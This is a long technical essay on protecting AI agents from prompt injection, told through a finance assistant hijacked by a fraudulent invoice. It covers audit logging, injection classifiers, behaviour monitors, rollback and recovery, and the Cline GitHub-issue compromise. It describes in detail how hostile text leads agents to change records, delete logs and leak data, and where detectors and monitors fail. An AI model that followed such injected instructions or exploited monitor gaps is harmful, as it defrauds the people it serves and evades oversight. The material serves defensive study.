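The list doesn't show which document caused the change, and by noon it may include forty invoices. Searching them for the number ending 4471 would probably narrow them to one. The company can then use the hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, to look for other agents that read the same invoice. Notes in the assistant's memory need provenance too. Otherwise, an investigator could trace a bad payment in April to a saved note but not to the March invoice behind it.

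Sources disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and the model's provider may forbid customers to record it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring it. If a model read a hostile invoice and its reasoning then mentioned a "new remittance policy" that nobody wrote, the finance department would have a useful lead. But the reasoning would be weak evidence, because the model wrote it after reading the invoice. The tool call the model proposed and the change that resulted would be more reliable evidence.

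Logging everything can make it hard to find anything. The agencies point out that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and loosely structured. Separate fields make them easier to search. In tests on synthetic data by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a search of the structured fields for decisions by security checks returned only relevant entries, while just 1.3% of the results from an ordinary text search were relevant. The full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, so overhead is not a good reason to omit the fields.

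### When a trusted identity carries out the attack

An accurate log of names and actions can still fail to reveal an attack. In the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing scenario, the attacker works through a compromised tool, but the log correctly shows the purchasing agent changing contracts and approving payments under its own identity, so nothing in the log gives a reviewer a reason to look further.

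The reviewer needs to know on whose behalf the agent acted. Context provenance would show that output from the compromised tool preceded each approval. A link to the task an employee had assigned would show that nobody had asked for a contract change. The agencies therefore recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) leave open how to tie an agent's actions back to a person's authorisation and ask the public for answers.

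### Logs that agents can't alter

In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent install security patches and gives it broad write access to files. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch to every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, since its permissions allow it to delete the logs even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. Firewall logs record network connections, so the company may have lost evidence of the insider's other actions.

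The agent must have no permission to change or delete log entries, because detecting an attack afterward depends on a record of what happened. If the agent can edit that record, a hostile instruction can make it do so, even if the company has told it to leave the logs alone. The log would then be least reliable for the sessions in which the agent obeyed an attacker, which are the ones the company most needs to investigate.

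The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents in environments without write access to logs. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it. For the accounts assistant, the policy gate and the records system would write the log entries to storage that accepts additions but not edits.

An administrator, or an attacker who takes over the logging computer, might still be able to alter old entries. A hash chain makes this visible:

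1. The logging system calculates a hash of each entry.
2. It includes that hash in the next entry.
3. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the entry after it.
4. The company regularly saves the latest hash on a separate system.

Step 4 is necessary because someone with enough access could rewrite the whole chain so that all the hashes match. *aiAuthZ* (2026) explains that only a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere would reveal the change.

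Bindschaedler and colleagues save these hashes on a public blockchain, which helps when two organisations are in a dispute and have no third party they both trust. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, so it would be enough for the finance department's log. In their tests, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. But it can't guarantee that entries written after an attacker takes over the computer are true, or that every action was logged. The company can partly close this gap by comparing independent records. A change to the supplier file that appears in neither the assistant's log nor any employee's log is a warning sign.

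Detailed logs also accumulate confidential invoices and bank details. The system in *aiAuthZ* makes the content of old entries unrecoverable after a set period but keeps the hashes and decisions, so the chain remains verifiable. After that period, the company could prove that a change took place but couldn't read the invoice that led to it, so the period should be longer than it usually takes to discover a fraud.

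### Content classifiers

A content classifier, usually a small AI model, estimates whether a piece of text contains injected instructions.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen classifiers on the text that agents actually receive from their tools. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each benchmark task without an AI model, which produced outputs known to be harmless, and then planted attacks in the data and ran the same calls again. The benchmarks were AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A third benchmark, BIPIA, plants instructions in emails, tables and code advice. These five classifiers show how much the results varied:

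| Classifier | False alarms on harmless AgentDojo outputs, default setting | Harmless AgentDojo tasks affected | Hits on AgentDojo | Hits on τ-bench | Hits on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
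| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

For the three columns of hits, Liu adjusted each classifier to flag 1% of harmless items. PIGuard found nearly every attack in BIPIA but almost none in AgentDojo. At its default setting, it gave its highest possible score to a tool output that merely confirmed a new password.

Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's training set includes more than 1,100 inputs from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs trained its classifier on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found no text from the three benchmarks in the sources for those examples. However, PIGuard's training data also included most of the τ-bench attacks as short prompts, and PIGuard did no better on those than on attacks missing from its training data.

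A buyer therefore learns little from a high score on somebody else's benchmark. ProtectAI v2 raised false alarms on 1.2% of ordinary business emails, but on 30% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. The finance department should test a classifier on its own supplier records and payment confirmations. It should also expect the classifier to catch fewer attacks than the table shows, because Liu used fixed attacks and real attackers can adapt.

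### Sequences, habits and the user's task

Other detectors look at what the agent does. The simplest apply rules to sequences of actions. The path-dependent policies that a gate can enforce also work on logs, where they raise alarms instead of blocking calls. For example, a rule could flag any session in which the assistant reads an outside email, changes a bank account and schedules a payment to that account within a week. A clerk can easily understand why such a rule raised an alarm. But the rule covers only sequences that someone has anticipated, and an honest supplier who changes banks just before a payment will trigger it too.

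A second approach compares the agent's behaviour with a baseline of its normal activity, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. If the assistant normally changes two accounts a week and one morning changes nine, someone should investigate. This comparison wouldn't reveal a single fraudulent change in an ordinary week.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic set of normal and hijacked agent sessions. One detector, which uses the names of the tools called and features such as the number of calls, raised false alarms on 19% of harmless sessions. When they hid all the tool names to imitate an agent with entirely new tools, the rate rose to 66%. None of the trained detectors did better than chance on the AgentDojo benchmark. A company that connects its assistant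 to a new payment system should therefore recheck its detectors before trusting their alarms.

Detectors can also compare each action with what the user asked for. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, gives an AI model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. The monitor doesn't read tool outputs, so the text of a hostile invoice can't influence it directly. Anthropic's auto mode classifier similarly reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Without tool outputs, however, the classifier can't always trace where the agent got its information. If the clerk never mentioned an account number, the classifier can't tell whether the assistant took it from company records or from somewhere else.

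Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck with two different models. The last column assumes that 2% of sessions are hijacked:

| Detector | Test data | Hits | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and behaviour | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence of tool calls | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
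| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

AlignmentCheck worked on both benchmarks without training on either, which suggests that comparing actions with the task is a sounder basis for detection than learning how one set of agents behaves. But Meta had already evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo, so its results there may overstate its performance. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the false alarm rate was about eight times higher on AgentDrift than on AgentDojo. AgentDrift's harmless sessions include deliberately difficult ones.

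Another advantage of checking actions is that it rarely flags attacks that fail. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged only 6.3% of the AgentDojo sessions in which the agent encountered an injected instruction but didn't achieve the attacker's goal. This would help a clerk who has to stop payments, but a security team that wants to know how often attacks are attempted would also need a content classifier.

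### Periodic audits

An audit of many past actions can reveal patterns that no single alarm would. Anthropic re-examined coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

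Because this audit covered only flagged sessions, it couldn't show how much harm the safety systems had missed. To estimate that, a company also has to examine a random sample of sessions that raised no alarm. In the finance department, an auditor could phone twenty randomly chosen suppliers each quarter to confirm the account number on file. The calls would reveal a wrong account number whether it came from a hidden instruction, a forged invoice or a typing error. But if the company had thousands of suppliers, a sample of twenty would probably miss a single bad record.

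### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 documents in a year, of which 1,000 are hostile. A detector that catches 95% of the hostile documents and flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.7% of its alarms would be correct.

Now suppose the same agents attempt 2,020 changes to bank details, 20 of them hostile. A detector with the same two rates produces very different results:

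| | Documents | Attempted bank changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,020 |
| Hostile | 1,000 | 20 |
| True alarms | 950 | 19 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 20 |
| Hostile items missed | 50 | 1 |
| Alarms that are real | 8.7% | about 49% |

The difference comes from the base rate, the share of items that are hostile before anyone checks them. If `p` is the base rate, `h` the hit rate and `f` the false alarm rate, then:

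`share of alarms that are real = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))`

An alarm multiplies the odds that an item is hostile by `h/f`, which is 95 here. The odds rise from 1:999 to 95:999 for documents, and from 1:100 to 95:100, or nearly even, for bank changes. About one item in 96 has to be hostile before half of this detector's alarms are real.

Abbasi and colleagues credit Axelsson with describing this effect for computer intrusion detection in 2000. It's easy to miss in published evaluations because their test samples contain so many attacks or anomalies, between 16% and 86% in the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined. The same problem affects detectors of ordinary agent failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculates that if 1% of an agent's runs fail, only 6% of one detector's alarms would be real. It recommends setting the alarm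 threshold according to how many alarms staff can handle.

The example's rates favor the detector. Only three of Liu's fifteen classifiers reached a 95% hit rate at 1% false alarms, each on just one of the three benchmarks. Injections on the open web are also far rarer than one in a thousand. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 8 per million. At that rate, roughly one in 1,300 of the example detector's alarms would be real. The study searched only for known phrases, so it will have missed some injections, but even if there were ten times as many, nearly all alarms would be false.

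Google scanned the web for injections in a separate study and reported an "overwhelming number of false positive detections", many of them from research papers and articles about prompt injection. It therefore searched for known phrases first, had Gemini assess the matches and sent the results to human reviewers. An accounts inbox presumably has a higher base rate of injections than the web, since fraudsters target it, but the finance department won't know the rate until it measures it. The rate can also change quickly. Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

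### Where to place detectors

On these figures, detectors are better placed at rare, consequential actions if a person has to investigate each alarm. At ten minutes per alarm, the document detector would create about 1,800 hours of work, roughly a year's work for one employee, while the bank change detector would create six and a half hours. If the bank change detector examines the proposed call at E2, the gate can also hold the change while someone investigates, so the two together are preventive relative to E3.

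The same rates won't necessarily hold for documents and tool calls, because the two provide different evidence. The benefit also depends on hostile items being more common among the actions than among the documents. That is plausible for bank changes, since most emails don't involve them and few suppliers change banks in a given year. It's less plausible for routine payments.

With only 2,020 changes a year, the company could skip the detector and phone the supplier about each one. This would also catch the hostile change that the detector misses. The detector could still put the most suspicious requests at the top of the list. It is more important for actions too frequent to check one by one, such as scheduling payments to existing accounts.

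Detectors that read documents remain useful if responding to a false alarm causes little disruption. Anthropic's coding agent uses one that adds a warning to the context when a tool output looks like an injection attempt, and the agent then continues its work. The accounts software could similarly mark the session as suspicious and require an extra check if the assistant later proposes a change to bank details. Nobody would have to read 9,990 false alarms. If the software deleted every flagged document instead, thousands of genuine invoices and emails would disappear, and some suppliers would go unpaid.

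### The time limit

An alarm prevents a loss only if someone can respond before the harm becomes final. Counting from the moment the attack succeeds, this requires:

`time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is final`

Even an accurate check protects the money only if it finds a fraudulent change in time to cancel the payment. Suppose the assistant changes a supplier's account number on Monday morning and the next payment leaves on Friday. An overnight comparison of the supplier file reveals the change on Tuesday. A clerk reaches the supplier on Wednesday, learns that it hasn't changed banks and cancels the payment. If the payment had been due on Monday afternoon, the comparison would have found the change too late.

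False alarms use up this time as well. The document detector's 10,940 alarms, spread over 250 working days, come to about 44 a day, or more than seven hours of work. One clerk could barely keep up, and a week's holiday would leave a backlog of over 200 alarms. A real alarm might then wait days for review, even if the software had raised it within a second.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and recommend monitoring that can pause an agent as well as alert staff. A pause gives staff more time to decide, if it also stops payments the agent has already scheduled. Anthropic's classifier stops the agent and hands over to a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Dehghantanha proposes time-to-contain as a security metric, which is a useful addition to the hit rate because it includes the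 time an alarm waits for someone to respond.

Some harms, such as a leaked supplier list, happen as soon as the call executes, so only a check at E2 that holds the call can prevent them. Abbasi and colleagues scored finished sessions, so their hit rates count hijacks that could be detected afterwards, not harmful actions prevented. A company could lose every payment despite a 90% hit rate in such a test, if all the alarms arrived after the money had left and it couldn't be recovered.

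## Correcting the damage and restoring a safe state

Suppose the finance department's detective controls catch an attack, but late. On Monday at 09:14, the accounts assistant followed instructions in a fraudulent invoice and replaced supplier 1182's account, ending 2093, with one ending 4471. It saved the new number in its memory and emailed the whole supplier list to the invoice's author. On Wednesday it paid a genuine $50,000 bill into the attacker's account. On Thursday morning, a clerk reading the log notices the change. Corrective controls can restore the record completely and may recover some of the money, but they can't make the supplier list secret again.

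### From stopping the agent to restarting it

The correction has nine steps:

1. Stop the agent. The clerk halts the assistant and puts every payment it has scheduled on hold.
2. Revoke its credentials. An administrator cancels the assistant's passwords and access tokens, in case the attacker has copies.
3. Find everything the hostile text touched. An investigator looks for every session that read the invoice and lists the records, payments, messages and memories that followed.
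4. Restore records. A clerk phones the supplier to confirm the account ending 2093 and puts it back.
5. Take compensating actions. The head of accounts payable asks the bank to recall the $50,000 and pays the supplier.
6. Clean memory and search indexes. The saved account number has to go, along with anything the assistant derived from it.
7. Remove the cause. Deleting the invoice leaves the company open to the next one, so the records system should start refusing bank changes that no employee has requested.
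8. Notify those affected. Every supplier on the leaked list needs a warning about forged invoices and payment requests.
9. Decide when to restart.

The steps don't have to be done strictly in order. Someone should call the bank within minutes, because the attacker will try to move the money on. Cleaning should wait until the investigator has copied the logs and the memory, since step 6 destroys evidence needed for step 3.

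### Why stopping isn't enough

Stopping the assistant leaves the supplier record wrong, so a clerk who pays supplier 1182 by hand will send the money to the attacker. Clearing the assistant's conversation doesn't fix the record either. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that resetting a model's message history doesn't undo what the agent has already written elsewhere.

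An abrupt stop can also leave work half done. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car. The customer has paid for two parts of a trip that can't go ahead. The accounts assistant could cause a similar problem if someone stops it after it sends a payment but before it marks the invoice as paid. The invoice would still look open, so a clerk might pay it again.

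Restarting an agent from a saved checkpoint can also repeat actions it has already completed. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point just before a completed payment, and it paid again in all ten trials. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guarantees that an action happens exactly once.

In a gentler stop, the policy gate would refuse new calls, let the current one finish and list the tasks still open. If the current call is the harmful one, letting it finish is the wrong choice, so the clerk also needs an immediate stop.

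The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI (June 2026), which extends its technical standard for AI in government agencies, requires agencies to plan at the design stage how to stop an agent. They must set minimum technical requirements for kill switches and map the switches to operational controls. They must also design fail-safes, such as automatic rollbacks and alerts, that auditors can check. Each agency has to work out the details. For the accounts assistant, the requirements might cover who can use the switch, how fast it must work and whether it also holds scheduled payments.

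### Revoking credentials: the Cline compromise

In December 2025, Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding tool, set up an agent to read new issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on its GitHub page. The agent could run commands, so a malicious issue title could make it run an attacker's code. The attacker could then reach the system that publishes new versions of Cline and steal its credentials.

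Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw and describes his attempts to report it in *Clinejection* (2026). His timeline and Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) agree on what followed (times are Pacific):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no useful reply |
| 9 February | Khan publishes it; within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and starts replacing credentials |
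| 10 February | Someone claiming to hold working Cline credentials emails Khan, who tells Cline |
| 11 February | Cline assures Khan that all previously issued publishing tokens are revoked |
| 17 February, 03:26 | An attacker uses a token that still works to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool |
| 17 February, 11:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, and seven minutes later marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid |

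Cline correctly replaced its tokens for two extension marketplaces, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes the command-line tool. Its staff checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. The exposed token stayed valid for eight more days.

Cline had also audited its past releases by 11 February and found no unauthorised ones, but an unused token can still work. The reliable test is to try the old credential and confirm that the system rejects it. Cline now requires staff to verify the credential itself. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, so staff can't overlook one.

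StepSecurity, an outside security company, detected the bad release at 03:40, 14 minutes after publication, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Correction took about eight hours, during which developers downloaded the package roughly 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traced the attacker's initial access to a GitHub issue with a prompt injection in its title.

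The damage was small because the attacker only installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' computers. Someone with worse intentions could have done more harm in the same eight hours. Publishing a clean version didn't repair the affected computers, so Cline had to ask users to update its tool and then uninstall OpenClaw themselves.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The assistant's three harmful actions differ in how far the company can undo them:

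| Action | Type | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the supplier's account number | Reversible | Restore the old number from the record's version history |
| Paid $50,000 to the attacker | Compensable | Ask the bank to recall the payment |
| Emailed the supplier list | Irreversible | Warn the suppliers |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a finer scale, from R0 for actions that change nothing to R4 for irreversible ones. R1 actions can be restored exactly. R2 actions need a further step to reach an acceptable equivalent, at a known, limited cost. Recovery from R3 actions needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. On this scale, an accidental overpayment to an honest supplier is probably R2. A payment to a fraudster looks more like R3, because recovery depends on the banks and on whether any money is left. Calling the $50,000 "compensable" is therefore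 slightly optimistic.

Exact restoration has three requirements:

- The company has a complete record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

The supplier record could meet all three conditions on Monday afternoon. By Wednesday evening it no longer met the last one, because the bank had acted on the false number.

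Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can connect to. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. These ratings are drafts, and they don't measure how often agents use each tool. The ratings are hard to assign. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and agreed with the draft on 75. In 67 of the other 73, his rating was less optimistic than the draft.

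### Why disclosure is the hardest to correct

The company can restore a record because it controls the record, but after a disclosure, somebody else knows the information. The company has no access to the attacker's computer and can't tell how many copies of the supplier list exist. Deleting the sent email removes it only from the company's own mailbox.

Compensation also works badly for leaks, because no payment or message can put the company back where it was. If the bank returns the $50,000, by contrast, the company has recovered roughly everything except the time and the worry. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme lets a company lower most ratings to suit its circumstances, such as having good backups, but doesn't allow this for disclosures.

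The company can sometimes make the leaked information less useful. Properly revoking a password or access token stops it from working, though the company must still correct whatever the attacker did with it in the meantime. A supplier list is harder to deal with, because suppliers won't all open new bank accounts and can't change the prices they charged last year. A prompt warning at least lets them treat odd requests with suspicion. The company should avoid sending it through the assistant's mailbox, which the attacker may be able to read or imitate.

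Because correction is so weak here, a company may also want to limit how many irreversible actions an agent can take before a person reviews its work.

### Snapshots

*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal for making agents' actions reversible. It suggested letting people review actions after an agent had taken them, with an undo function for mistakes and limits on the damage from actions that couldn't be undone. Later systems have worked out much of the engineering.

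The simplest method is a snapshot, a saved copy of everything as it was at one moment. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, take snapshots of an agent's files and running programs between tool calls. Remote services often have no snapshot function, so their software handles those differently:

1. It intercepts each request to change a remote database.
2. It rejects the request if it has no way of reversing it.
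3. Otherwise, it saves the affected rows and makes the change in a single operation.
4. To go back, it reverses the database changes, latest first, and then restores the local snapshot.

Taking snapshots added 3% to the completion time in 50 database tasks and 1% in system administration tasks. Such a small slowdown is little reason to avoid them.

A more serious limitation is that the system assumes nobody else is changing the same data. This is reasonable for a programmer's private test database, but clerks and the accounts assistant edit the same supplier file all day. If the company restores Sunday night's copy on Thursday, it will erase the attacker's change along with three days of legitimate work.

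Waghmare and Sufi tested two ways to undo an agent's edits to small text files. In four files, someone else edited a different paragraph after the agent's edit. Restoring the snapshot taken before the agent's edit erased the later edit in all four. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's change, preserved it in all four. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

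A database can do something similar with a conditional update:

```
UPDATE suppliers
SET account_ending = '2093'
WHERE supplier_id = 1182
  AND account_ending = '4471'
```

This command restores the old number only if the attacker's number is still there. If the supplier really did change banks on Tuesday and a clerk entered the new details, the command leaves the clerk's entry in place. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, such reversals restored the right value when nobody had touched the row since, and left later changes intact. They tried only a handful of cases and never had two people writing at once, so a busy finance system would need more testing.

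### Holding actions before they become final

Another approach is to delay the action so there is less to undo. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. File changes go into a temporary copy, and emails, payments and other outward actions wait in an outbox. When the agent has finished, the software checks everything together, including which information went into each message. It then either applies all the file changes and releases the outbox, or discards both.

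This check can catch harmful combinations of calls, as can the policy gate's rules about what an agent has already read. On Monday, the software could have detected that the outgoing email contained text from the supplier file, and that the request for it appeared only in an invoice. In 45 test workflows designed to go wrong, an ordinary agent carried out a forbidden action every time. Cordon stopped all 45 before anything became final, while versions of earlier defences stopped 14. The researchers built those versions themselves, so the gap might be smaller against the original products. Undoing the temporary changes took a median of about 4 milliseconds. Tasks ran about a quarter faster than with the ordinary agent, excluding time spent waiting for approvals.

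An outbox protects only the actions still inside it. Once Cordon has released a payment, the company is back to asking the bank for help. If the checks miss a well-forged invoice, Cordon releases the payment immediately.

With the two-day hold on first payments to changed accounts, Wednesday's $50,000 would still have been waiting on Thursday morning. The clerk could have cancelled it, which is far easier than recalling a payment already sent.

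### Undoing work across several tools

Many tasks involve several services with no shared way to undo changes. The saga pattern, which databases used long before agents, pairs each step with a compensating action, such as cancelling a flight after booking it. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the steps already completed, usually in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (2025) applied the pattern to groups of AI agents, using a language model to plan the task and find the compensating actions.

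Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, keeps a log of every tool call and leaves the agent to work as usual. When a call fails, RAC retries it, looks for an alternative and, if neither works, uses the log to undo the earlier calls. They added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention and ran each task three times per system, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small model:

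| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fails temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine fails permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Three runs are too few for firm conclusions, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test it. Still, the flight task results are discouraging. The task only requires the agent to cancel two bookings, yet every system failed all three times when they repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Recovery can also run out of control. Without a spending limit, SagaLLM got stuck replanning the permanent-failure task and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions.

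RAC's more serious weakness for security is that it treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. It would therefore find nothing to undo for the email with the supplier list, and its report of a successful rollback would be misleading. Planarian rejects any call it can't reverse, which is safer but would stop the accounts assistant from paying anyone. A sensible compromise for the finance department is to let irreversible calls through the gate only with approval, and to list them separately in any rollback report.

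Recovery also needs a trigger. RAC normally starts when a tool reports an error, although developers can add prompts that check for other problems. The fraudulent bank change produced no error because the records system did what the assistant asked, so nothing would have started a rollback until the clerk read the log on Thursday.

### Cleaning memory and search indexes

The assistant's memory still contains a note that supplier 1182 uses the account ending 4471. By Thursday it may also contain a summary of recent supplier changes that repeats the number. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states that "fault removal is not state recovery." In this case, if the clerk deletes the note but misses the summary, the assistant can learn the false number again from the summary.

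The repair method uses provenance records, in which the agent's software logs which memories and tool results led to each statement, action and new memory. Once someone has identified the bad memory, the method follows these records forward to everything that might depend on that memory. It keeps items that also have support from an unaffected source, disables derived memories that repeat the false information, and reruns only the steps needed for a correct answer.

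In 150 test cases, the method answered correctly 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. It also kept all the harmless memories and made 41.8% fewer model calls. However, the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent reused the repaired memory, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. For bank details, the recurrence rate matters more, because a wrong payment next month costs as much as one today. The finance department could accept the higher cost of a broader repair, or have the gate permanently block the account ending 4471, whatever the assistant remembers.

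Agents are not very good at cleaning their own memories. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted false memories in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, then asked the agents to repair them. In one example, which is close to the accounts assistant's job, a supplier's document describes a temporary payment procedure. The agent saves the procedure without its end date and weeks later pays an obsolete account.

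On average, the agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86.3% of cases. They did this and kept every harmless memory they were supposed to keep in only 56.1% of cases. Results ranged from 21% to 93%, and the same memory system, A-MEM, produced both extremes with different agent software and models. The request didn't say which memory was false, so the agents had a harder task than correcting a record already known to be wrong. A company that already knows what's wrong should probably use an ordinary database search instead of the agent.

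Copies of the hostile text can survive in less obvious places. A-MEM stored one planted note both in a file and in its search database. If the company's document search includes the fraudulent invoice, the assistant could find it again later and bring the hostile text back into its context. Someone has to remove the invoice from the collection and update the index.

To save time, the server that runs the model may also keep partial results from text it has already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which these stored results changed 25 of 63 decisions after a rollback, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored results fixed every case. The problem occurs only if a server session stays open across the rollback, so the assistant should start a new session after an incident.

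### Finding the last known safe state

According to the Australian Government's addendum, agencies should be able to halt an agent quickly, contain the harm and "restore the last known safe state." They first have to find out which state that is. The last backup before the clerk noticed the change, from Wednesday night, contains the false account number. Sunday night's backup predates the invoice, but it's safe only if the attacker hadn't sent an earlier invoice. The investigator should search older emails for the same sender, wording and account number before treating Sunday's backup as safe.

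The company can compare Sunday's backup with the current file and examine every difference that came from an affected session, instead of restoring the whole backup. This takes longer than a full restore, but it keeps the clerks' work from Monday to Thursday.

If the company retires the assistant, the addendum's shutdown criterion applies. It requires agencies to securely shut down an agent's processes, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose the tools, logs and resources that belong only to it. After an attack, the company should remove the logs last, because the bank, the police or an insurer may ask for them.

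### Deciding when to restart

While the assistant is off, clerks process invoices by hand and the backlog grows, so the finance department will feel pressure to restart early. It helps to set the conditions before an incident. For the accounts assistant, they could be:

- The old credentials fail when an administrator tries them.
- The records system refuses an unrequested bank change, whatever the assistant asks for.
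- A search finds the account ending 4471 nowhere in supplier records, memory or search indexes.
- Staff have phoned every supplier whose details changed in an affected session.
- The head of accounts payable has approved the restart in writing.

Sending the fraudulent invoice through the assistant again is a useful extra test, but passing it is weaker evidence than meeting the second condition. The company could also restart the assistant in stages, allowing only lookups and drafts at first, then restoring its ability to schedule payments after a week or two without incidents.

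Companies have little research on recovery to guide them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed 50 papers on agent security, including ten benchmarks. None of the ten measured how long recovery takes or how quickly revoking an agent's access contains an attack. *Clawed and Dangerous* recommends that companies specify how recovery will work when they deploy an agent. The finance department could rehearse this by changing a test supplier's account number and timing how long staff need to put everything right.

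## How the three types work together and fail together

No control described so far stops every attack, so companies combine several. In the finance department, the policy gate blocks most of the harmful requests the model makes, a clerk reading the log finds some of the rest, and the bank may return some of the money. The combination is much safer than the best control alone only if the controls miss different attacks.

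### The argument for layered controls

Engineers call the use of several layers of protection defence in depth. They often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which an accident happens only where the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research that governments commissioned, suggests independent and overlapping layers for general-purpose AI, so that others still work if one fails. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

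1. No single control is reliable enough for the harm at stake.
2. An attack causes a loss only if it gets past every layer.
3. The layers fail for different reasons, so an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.
4. The chance of getting past all the layers is therefore the product of their failure rates, which is far smaller than any one of them.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the benefit of combining safety techniques depends on whether they fail independently. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the ten together still fail 10% of the time, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be better.

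The first premise is well supported for agents, since nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore an instruction in an invoice. The second needs more care because detective and corrective controls form a single layer, which works only if both parts do. Noticing a fraudulent payment doesn't bring the money back, and nobody asks the bank to recall a payment that looks genuine. A finance department with one control of each type therefore has two layers around the model rather than three.

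The third premise is the weakest. Layers with overlapping failures still help unless the overlap is complete, but the company can no longer multiply their failure rates to get the combined rate. A list of controls doesn't show how much their failures overlap. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI models safe and tentatively concluded that the cheapest and most widely used ones share almost all their failure conditions.

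### Calculating the expected loss

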